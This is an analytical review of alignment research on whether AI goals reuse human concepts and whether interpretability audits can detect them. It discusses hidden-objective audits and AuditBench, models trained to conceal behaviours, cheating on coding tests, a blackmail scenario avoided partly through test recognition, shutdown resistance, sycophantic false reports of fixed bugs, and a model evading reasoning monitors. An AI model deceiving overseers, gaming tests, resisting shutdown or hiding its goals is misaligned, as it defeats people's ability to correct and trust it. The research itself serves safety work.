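Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, has disputed premise 2. He once wrote that an AI's thinking would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) and suggests that most of their disagreement comes from Yudkowsky's rejection of natural abstractions.

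In a reply under the post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron in an AI, because electrons are part of the outside world it has to predict. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they are about what one can do with things, and most when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. An AI that never experiences effort may have no equivalent concept, or may sort problems by which kind of method solves them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective, and that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is too.

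Wentworth says that if natural abstraction failed badly, attempts to read a model would at best find weak correlations that don't hold up in new situations. In that case, he would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's side of this disagreement a 10 to 20% chance of being right.

Another commenter replied that an AI has to model people's inner workings to predict them, so it will probably represent their values even if those values are reflective. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes on it. In the same way, knowing what people are getting at would help an AI predict their confused statements about what they want.

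For language models, this is a good but partial reply. Their training text often describes people finding things easy, hard or tedious, and a model has to predict when they will. But this teaches the model much more about how the concept applies to people than about how it applies to a program that developers can copy, pause or retrain. Marks and colleagues themselves observe that few characters in fiction are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. A developer who wants a corrigible assistant therefore has few existing characters to draw on. Training might adapt a related concept, such as obedience, but people who recognised it could still be wrong about which orders the assistant would obey.

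### Knowing what people want, and wanting it

The blogger dynomight separates the Knowing problem, getting an AI to know what we want, from the Wanting problem, getting it to want to do what we want. Pretraining on human text helps mainly with the Knowing problem. Premise 3 concerns the Wanting problem, and most of the serious objections are to that premise.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI far more capable than people with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't become drunk. If she did, her thinking would get sloppy and her predictions worse. They argue that a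 model can likewise learn to predict people without becoming like them, and that its performance comes from "something that isn't very human-like at all".

A model can predict a trait without having it, just as an actress can play a drunk while sober. But drunkenness is a convenient example, because it would interfere with her acting, while many goals would not interfere with predicting text. An actress who plays a poisoner also doesn't poison anyone, whereas a model playing a malicious programmer writes code with a real security hole. If a model plays a character consistently, that may be enough for us to predict what it will do, whatever is behind the performance.

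Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the performance would stay consistent. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that humane behaviour in training is little evidence of what a much smarter AI would do with many more options. More broadly, they think training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that merely happen to earn high rewards there. They often compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for many other things.

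The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this comparison leaves out pretraining. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model has concepts of helpfulness and honesty before post-training begins. He accepts that a model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks having them so early makes training more likely to build motivations out of them.

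He also points to how models had misbehaved by the time he wrote, shortly after the book came out. Some had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons that people could follow, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he warns that this could change fast. He complains that people often count a model's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is easy.

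Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that today's models would prove to have alien motivations if we really understood them, and some of the private reasoning that researchers have published strikes him as creepy. His list also includes only cases that people noticed and could explain, so it may underrepresent stranger motives.

The fine-tuning experiments by Nadaf and by Wang and colleagues are better evidence for premise 3 because the researchers changed the strength of a concept inside the model and watched its behaviour change, rather than only interpreting what the model had done. However, they have done this mostly with concepts of bad characters. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* asked whether "Molochian" values, roughly those of destructive competition, might be natural abstractions too. The ease with which fine-tuning brings out villainous characters suggests that training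 can find bad concepts as well as good ones.

### Will the concept be active when it matters?

Critics have given Premise 4 less attention. Marks and colleagues say only that traits "might be" active as a model works, and a trait could affect behaviour without being active in a detectable form. A person who grew up poor may save money out of habit without thinking about poverty. Training could likewise turn a trait into many small habits, each tied to its own situation, and a researcher looking for one shared concept would find little.

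Auditors can also miss a concept that is active. Marks and colleagues expect their argument to help most with methods that start from a hypothesis, such as checking a model for a list of traits. Such a check won't detect a dangerous trait that isn't on the list, even if the trait is active.

They are also unsure whether the working notes that reasoning models write before answering will stay readable. If a model treats these notes as the Assistant's thoughts, the notes should remain in ordinary language, because that is how a character would think on paper. If the notes are only a tool for calculating the answer, training could gradually turn them into a code that earns better scores but that nobody can read.

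### A goal people can name can still be the wrong one

Suppose a company wants a helpful assistant and trains a model on replies that human raters scored highly. Raters usually approve of helpful replies, so the model could earn high scores by aiming at either helpfulness or approval. It already has both concepts from pretraining. In this example, training happens to make approval the model's goal.

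An assistant whose goal is approval would go unnoticed for a while, because it gives the same answer as a helpful one when asked for a recipe or the capital of Peru. The difference could show when a user is obviously proud of a business plan with a flaw that will take months to come to light. A helpful assistant mentions the flaw, while one whose goal is approval may praise the plan. If a programmer asks the approval-seeking assistant to fix a bug that it can't fix, it may write a convincing report saying that the bug is gone, especially if the programmer seems too busy to check.

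Children face a similar choice between targets. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some combination of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", both of which are easy to understand. A few people learn only the second rule, and Alexander thinks such a person would probably steal all the time if given absolute power.

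All four premises can be true of the approval-seeking assistant. Approval is a common human concept, and the model could represent it simply and activate it in every conversation. Anyone who has worked with a people-pleaser could predict much of what the assistant would do. Approval would still be the wrong goal, because the company wanted helpfulness.

If the company's developers could name the goal, they could write test questions to which the pleasing answer and the useful answer differ, and tell raters to reward accurate but unwelcome replies. They couldn't do either if they had no words for the goal. But they would first have to suspect that the goal was approval, and an auditor looking for paranoia, ambition and resentment might find nothing wrong.

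Wentworth expected the main failure to be a system that training had optimised to look as if it were working. Developers make this more likely when they try many versions and keep the one that seems best, because an approval-seeking model is good at seeming best.

The name of a goal can also be too vague. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, but both fit the description. Someone who found this goal in a model and stated it in English would still not know what the model would do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that even an AI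 with many human-like drives would probably miss it.

### How human does a safe goal have to be?

Carlsmith accepts that an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can would need almost exactly the right values, because small errors in them would grow into enormous differences in the result. He thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and reliably rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

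He compares two AIs that both behave honestly in training. One is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from going rogue, schmonesty makes the second dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a dangerous situation that the AI actually meets. Two honest people would also disagree about what honesty requires in some far-fetched cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is a liar.

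Carlsmith's argument depends on how the AI uses the concept. An AI can use its concept of a cat to recognise photographs of cats or to search for the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they are still reliable enough for many purposes. A system searching for the most cat-like image would tend to find images that exploit errors in its concept. Carlsmith wants honesty to work like the classifier, as a filter that rules out dishonest actions. Such an AI would refuse to tell a lie today even if the lie would prevent it from telling five later.

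On this view, a goal's familiarity to people is a poor guide to its safety. The strange concept of schmonesty could be safer than the familiar concept of approval, because schmonesty might differ from honesty only in cases that never arise, while approval differs from helpfulness whenever the truth is unwelcome. That happens every day, and the difference matters most when nobody is going to check.

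Carlsmith thinks a filter would leave some problems unsolved. An AI told to make as much money as possible has a reason to look for actions that get past its filter, such as a misleading statement that is technically true. Giving honesty more weight may help, but too much weight could make the AI too cautious to be useful. These problems would remain even if the AI's concept of honesty were exactly the human one.

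Carlsmith also concedes that an alien concept makes an AI harder to predict. If we knew that a system recognised cats just as people do, we could guess which pictures would confuse it. If its concept of a cat were alien, we would have to rely more on testing it with unfamiliar pictures. Carlsmith thinks such testing could make fairly alien AIs trustworthy enough to help with safety research, but he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

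## Can researchers read such goals inside a model?

Researchers can often find a goal that has been planted in a model, but their success depends heavily on the kind of training used to plant it, even when the goal is the same. This complicates the argument that people will be able to read co-opted goals because they already know the concepts.

### Measuring a trait that has a name

Suppose a developer worries that an assistant is becoming sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with whatever they say. One way to check is with a persona vector, a direction in the activations that stands for a single trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to find one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

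1. A language model turns the description into opposite instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid", and writes questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers average its activations over the answers that show the trait, and separately over the answers that don't.
4. They subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

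To monitor the trait in a new conversation, they measure how far the model's activations, h, lie along the resulting vector, v:

score = (h · v) / (length of v)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation had only two numbers. If sycophantic answers averaged (3, 5) and candid ones (1, 5), the persona vector would be (2, 0). The fives cancel out because both sets of answers are about the same questions. A conversation with activations of (2.5, 9) would then score 2.5, since the 9 doesn't affect the score. That is closer to the sycophantic average of 3 than to the candid average of 1.

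Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to a model's activations makes the model show the corresponding trait. The same vector also tracks the trait whether it comes from an instruction, from examples in the conversation or from fine-tuning.

High scores can still be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues broke the vector for evil down into sparse autoencoder features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so two models with the same score might be evil in different ways. It may also be unclear whose trait the score reflects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) cites a finding that models use the same directions for an emotion whether the user, a third person or the assistant has it. If traits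 work similarly, a high score for hostility might only mean that the user is angry.

Like any check that starts from a list of traits, a persona vector can confirm or weaken a suspicion, but it can't provide one.

### Looking for an unknown objective

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a goal in a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They used a model trained to believe that reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model had learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

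Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, and the successful teams had both kinds of access, so it doesn't show whether looking inside the model or searching the data helped more.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the rest from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, and each model got one of two methods. The milder method trained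 the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

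The most useful tools worked without looking inside the model. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings for a text, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the target continue the user's message or the beginning of its own reply, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The five tools that used the model's activations helped much less. With documents and the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the models, and steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

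Some of this weakness comes from the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the final guesses, because the auditor used it too little, mistook noise for signal or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. But ten guesses is generous, and real auditors won't know in advance that a model is hiding something.

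All 14 behaviours have plain English descriptions, and the researchers planted each in several ways. When they used documents, the best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations. When they used conversations, it improved only modestly on chat, and that improvement largely disappeared after the stricter training against confession. Since the behaviours were the same, their familiarity can't explain the difference. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may be more likely to write about it.

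Some familiar behaviours were also much harder to find than others. In ordinary conversation, the auditor found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Deference often shows only when a user pushes back over several turns, so an auditor who asks single questions can easily miss it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

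An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences at each position across texts.

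To interpret an average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model's processing of a short prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and noted which words came out. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference, which exaggerated the changes from fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

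The researchers gave these results to an auditor based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best auditor without the results did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. When the auditor with the results could ask no questions, it still identified the purpose for 82%.

However, identifying the purpose of fine-tuning is easier than identifying a goal. For the models that became misaligned after training on bad advice, the auditor could pass by naming the subject, such as medicine, or by recognising that the advice was bad. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which would fit a careful adviser just as well. A high grade required much more detail, and the auditor earned one for only 30% of the models, compared with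 1% without the activation results.

Minder and colleagues also studied why the traces were so clear. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same subject, so a model can predict the documents better by keeping that subject slightly active even when it reads unrelated text. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary web text. The signal therefore seems to be a form of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't help elsewhere.

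If so, more varied training should make the subject harder to read. In experiments that taught models false facts, adding one unrelated web document for every fine-tuning document meant that the auditor could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. The added documents also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but they affected the other two much less. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

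The 91% success rate came mostly from repetitive training data, so it doesn't show that familiar concepts are easy to read. Many experiments on planted goals use this kind of data, but developers usually train their assistants on far more varied data.

### Words that a model could say

Another method tries to read what a model is processing without comparing it with an earlier version. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could put into words if someone asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, both immediately and later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally makes the model inclined to say and not its role in one particular text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

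word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of activations, J is a table of their average effects on the model's final layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words give a rough reading of the activations. The J-space is the researchers' name for the patterns that combine a few of these word directions.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

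They also split the activation patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part usually held only 6 to 7% of a pattern's variance. But swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the pattern. So in the tasks they tested, a small part of the activations had most of the influence on what the model reported.

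Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 audit. Even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words as it began to reply. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. An older method, which skips the correction for later layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

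This result is striking, but the researchers already knew the objective. Most of the other words on the list were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor without a hypothesis would have had to pick out the two that mattered. Those two words also don't show what the model is trying to do, since a model that had learned to avoid the biases of reward models might well produce them too.

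They got a similar result with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model started its answer, even when there was no test to cheat on. These words had already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. They became stronger after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training weakened them but did not remove them. The lens showed none of these words on requests unrelated to coding. The model also misbehaved mainly on coding tasks, so an auditor who asked only about cooking or politics would have found nothing wrong.

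The lens can also reveal one reason a model behaves well. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early on. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model therefore behaved well partly because it recognised a test, and researchers could not have told how much this mattered from its answers alone.

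Post-training seems to make it easier to tell whose point of view the lens is showing. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous overdose of a painkiller and said the pain had gone, the lens found "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished assistant while it was still reading the message. At the same point in the version that had only been pretrained, the lens found words such as "pain" and "feels". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that the J-space already exists after pretraining, so post-training seems to add the Assistant's reactions to an existing structure.

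Much of what a model does bypasses this structure, though. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model then said "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might likewise occur without appearing in the J-space.

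### The streetlight problem

Marks and colleagues worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers mostly find reused concepts because those are easier to interpret. The same effect could make audits look more successful than they are, because auditors can only count the goals they find.

Each tool favours familiar concepts. Researchers must describe a trait before they can compute its persona vector. The J-lens returns only words, and in its basic form only words that the model stores as a single token. Researchers can name a sparse autoencoder feature, such as the toxic persona, only if they recognise what the texts that activate it have in common. If a goal had no close human equivalent, all these tools might show nothing unusual, and auditors might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

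Tools that learn can develop blind spots. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a test on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A general oracle could recover the word from their activations. Oracles trained further on these same models became unable to read the concepts the models were hiding, although one would expect the extra training to help.

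Some evidence suggests that researchers can find things outside the existing inventory. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) subtracts from a model's activations everything that a reference set of features can explain, then trains a new sparse autoencoder on what remains. The researchers planted three odd objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In the remaining activity, they found features whose texts named the objective directly. Suppressing these features removed the planted behaviour completely, while matched controls were unaffected.

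This shows that a method isn't limited to a fixed list of known features. It doesn't show that the method can read an alien goal, because advertising a dessert is an ordinary human aim, even if the dessert is new. The researchers also found the features by comparing conversations where the objective affected the model's behaviour with conversations where it didn't. An auditor who didn't know when a goal affects behaviour couldn't make that comparison.

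A better test would use the same tools on two copies of one model, one with a goal known to reuse an existing concept and one with a goal known to be new. The familiar goal could be flattery, if researchers had first found a direction for it in the pretrained model and confirmed that steering with it produced flattery. The new goal might be to write replies that follow an arbitrary numerical rule that no one in the training text had followed. Before training, researchers would check that no known feature could produce this behaviour.

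The two goals would have to affect behaviour equally strongly and come from equally varied data, since repetitive data leaves traces of its own. An auditor might detect a strange goal but be unable to describe it, so it would be fairer to score auditors on predicting which of two replies the model will prefer than on describing the goal.

AuditBench doesn't make this comparison, because all of its behaviours have familiar human descriptions. Minder and colleagues vary how the training data is mixed, not whether the goal is new. The hidden objective that Gurnee and colleagues studied is a mixed case, because the model learned about the supposed biases in training, but pleasing a grader is a very common human motive. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the tools' success depends on reuse.

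Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, they write that it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Written reasoning in a heavily trained model

The case for reuse may be weakest for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, such as reasoning models. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their working notes. A model's monitorability is how much these notes reveal about its behaviour.

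OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its notes and less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on these notes.

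These findings don't show that Astra has an alien goal. As far as OpenAI could tell, its notes had not turned into a private code, and people also leave incriminating things out of what they write. A goal built from a human concept could become harder to read through the same kind of omission, particularly if the concept includes secrecy. The findings cover only written notes, so Astra's activations might still reveal what it leaves out of them.

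OpenAI also doesn't say that reinforcement learning caused the decline. Astra also has a new architecture that uses looped Transformers, which run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that this design alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would take it further, until models did all of their reasoning in a form that people couldn't read, not necessarily that it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

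## Does a goal made from a human concept stay human-like?

If an audit finds that an assistant has become malicious, auditors can use what they know about malicious people to guess what else it might do. This only works if the assistant behaves as a malicious person would. Two 2026 studies of models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning both found behaviour that would be hard to predict from what we know about people.

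### Models that do harm and describe themselves as safe

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, compared what misaligned models do with what they report about themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code from the original experiment, and the others contained bad advice about medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security.

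To measure harm, they asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, on topics such as discrimination and dangerous activities. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. A model's harm rate was the share of questions with at least one answer rated above 3.

They then showed each model two descriptions of AI systems, one clearly safe and one clearly harmful, and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on medicine, finance and sports picked the harmful system in 96 to 100% of trials, which fits their harm rates of 87 to 93%. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice picked the safe system every time, although their harm rates were 65%, 92% and 97%. Weckauff and colleagues call a harmful persona "coherent" if it identifies with the harmful system and "inverted" if it identifies with the safe one.

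In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an answer from the original Qwen and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. Qwen had written its answer to be harmless if the model's was harmful, and vice versa. The finance model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time but did no better than chance with its harmless ones. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time. Each model mostly chose the answer that fitted its description of itself, and neither seems to have recognised its own writing. The insecure-code model's description of itself was often wrong.

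These results matter to developers who hope to find misalignment by asking a model about itself. Weckauff and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) that models' ratings of themselves track how misaligned they are. A developer who relied on having each model choose between two descriptions of itself would have passed the security model, which had the highest harm rate of the six. Ratings on a scale were a little more informative. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original Qwen rated itself 0.04. A developer who could compare these ratings with the original's might have become suspicious.

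A model's description of itself can also change while its behaviour stays about the same. The researchers trained some models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice did, but they did about as much harm.

The coherent models may not have any special insight into themselves. A model fine-tuned to play a malicious assistant can answer as that character would when asked whether it is malicious. The inverted models are harder to explain. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found one direction in the activations for harmful behaviour and another, nearly at right angles to it, for self-assessment, so training could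 change one without the other. But they found this in every model, including the coherent ones, so it doesn't explain why training on medical advice changed both and training on legal advice didn't.

An inverted persona can still be human-like. Con men call themselves honest, and many people who do harm think of themselves as good. But the human analogy fits both results equally well. Someone imagining the sort of person who gives bad legal advice would probably picture much the same character as for bad medical advice, and so would expect the two models to describe themselves similarly. Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the datasets makes the difference. Until somebody does, we can use the analogy to explain a model's self-report afterwards but not to predict it.

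The split may be less clear than it looks, because the researchers trained each model only once and the models may have reacted to the wording of the descriptions. One harmful description, for instance, was about traditional gender roles, which have little to do with bad legal advice. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply. After training on medicine, finance or sports, it picked the harmful system 76 to 95% of the time, and after the other three datasets it picked the safe one 86 to 99% of the time.

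### A bad character, or a worse actor?

Weckauff and colleagues still assume that a misaligned model is playing some character, even if the character has a poor idea of itself. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play characters, which they call persona-model collapse.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. For each model, they compared the original with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each character, it rated 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values, such as "all children need to learn respect for authority", on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each question ten times, at a setting that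 makes a model's answers vary very little.

After training on insecure code, the models' characters became cruder and gave extreme answers far more often. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or 5 only 19% of the time, compared with 48% for the secure-code version and 73% for the insecure-code version.

They had also become less steady. Costa and Vicente measured steadiness with a score they call robustness:

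robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of the repeated ratings)

The standard deviation measures how much the ten ratings vary when the same character answers the same question. Robustness fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning the ratings varied roughly four times as much. But it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for much of the instability.

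Insecure code had a more distinctive effect on the size of the changes. When a character's ratings varied after secure-code training, they usually differed by one point. After insecure-code training, they more often differed by two or more. In the insecure-code version of GPT-4o, ratings differed by at least four points, almost the whole scale, for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question. The secure-code version had two such cases and the original had none.

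General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four lost detectable accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed the questionnaire's instructions perfectly when it only had to look up a number in a table.

On average, the characters' answers moved about 70% further apart, although "collapse" suggests that the characters became alike. This is largely to be expected when answers become more extreme, since two characters who answer 0 and 5 differ more than two who answer 2 and 3. The models could still tell the tour guide from the other characters, but they played each character more crudely and less consistently across attempts.

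Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage inside one of the Qwen models. They collected its activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio would be 10 if the characters differed equally along ten directions and no others, and 1 if they differed along only one. If a model had only shifted every character towards villainy by the same amount, the ratio would stay the same, because the differences between the characters would too.

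At the model's last layer, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. This is weak evidence, especially since it comes from one training run on each dataset. Fine-tuning also damaged this model badly. The coherence of its answers to open questions, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. The evidence from GPT-4o's answers is better, because its coherence was still 95.8 after insecure code, while its characters became much less stable.

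The effects were also smaller at a lower learning rate. When Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad advice this way, the average distance between characters grew by only 4 to 16%. Robustness fell by 38 to 47%, compared with a 26% fall after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

A misaligned model may have taken on a bad character, or it may have lost some of its ability to keep characters distinct and steady. Nadaf's experiments strongly support the first explanation for at least one model, since deleting the directions for a reckless speaker prevented the misalignment. Costa and Vicente accept that both may happen together, but they have a further reason to doubt that a bad character fully explains the misalignment. When the original models played an openly toxic person, they gave low ratings to caring for others and to fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, with no assigned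 role, gave high ratings to almost every moral value, including those two.

Costa and Vicente treat this as a sign that the assistant's own character has blurred. But it also resembles what Weckauff and colleagues found in their insecure-code model, which did harm and described itself as good. A moral-values questionnaire is also a self-report, so a villain who claims to care about fairness would get the same high scores.

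Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers for all the characters it plays. If the assistant still became misaligned, a change of character would be enough to explain the misalignment.

If the collapse is real, comparing a model to a person becomes less useful for predicting single replies. A spiteful person tends to hold the same grudges from one day to the next, but a model whose character wavers might give a spiteful answer and then a decent one to the same question, even if it is still recognisably spiteful on average. All of Weckauff and colleagues' models, for example, had higher harm rates over ten attempts than over one. An auditor who asks each question only once could easily miss the spiteful answers.

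### Is the character the only thing with goals?

The persona selection model explains an assistant's behaviour mostly by the Assistant's traits, but Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. They describe two views at opposite ends of a range and a compromise between them.

The shoggoth view is at one extreme. It is named after an alien monster from horror fiction, which a popular internet drawing shows wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. It would be like an actor who uses the role of Hamlet to call for higher pay for actors, though the network's mind need not be human-like. Even someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could be surprised, because the network could stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

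On the opposite view, called the operating system view, the network runs the Assistant much as a computer runs a program, and has no goals of its own. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but all the goals belong to the characters. If this is right, developers who gave the Assistant good goals would have solved most of the problem.

The router view allows for a small mechanism that selects which character speaks, as in the earlier example of a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. Marks and colleagues expect a router's power to be limited. It might stop working in situations unlike those in its training, and every reply would still come from some character.

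But even a simple router could make a goal hard to read. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.

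Bob would be telling the truth when he said that he didn't know who won, but the system as a whole would still be deceiving the user by choosing him to answer. Each character would be fully human-like and none would be lying, so an auditor looking for the activations that go with human lies might find nothing.

### Why the coin flips don't settle it

A fully trained assistant usually behaves like a pretrained model when it is given text that isn't formatted as a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook file. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with its own goals might be expected to show them in such text too. But a network with a reason to hide its goals might also write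 ordinary text.

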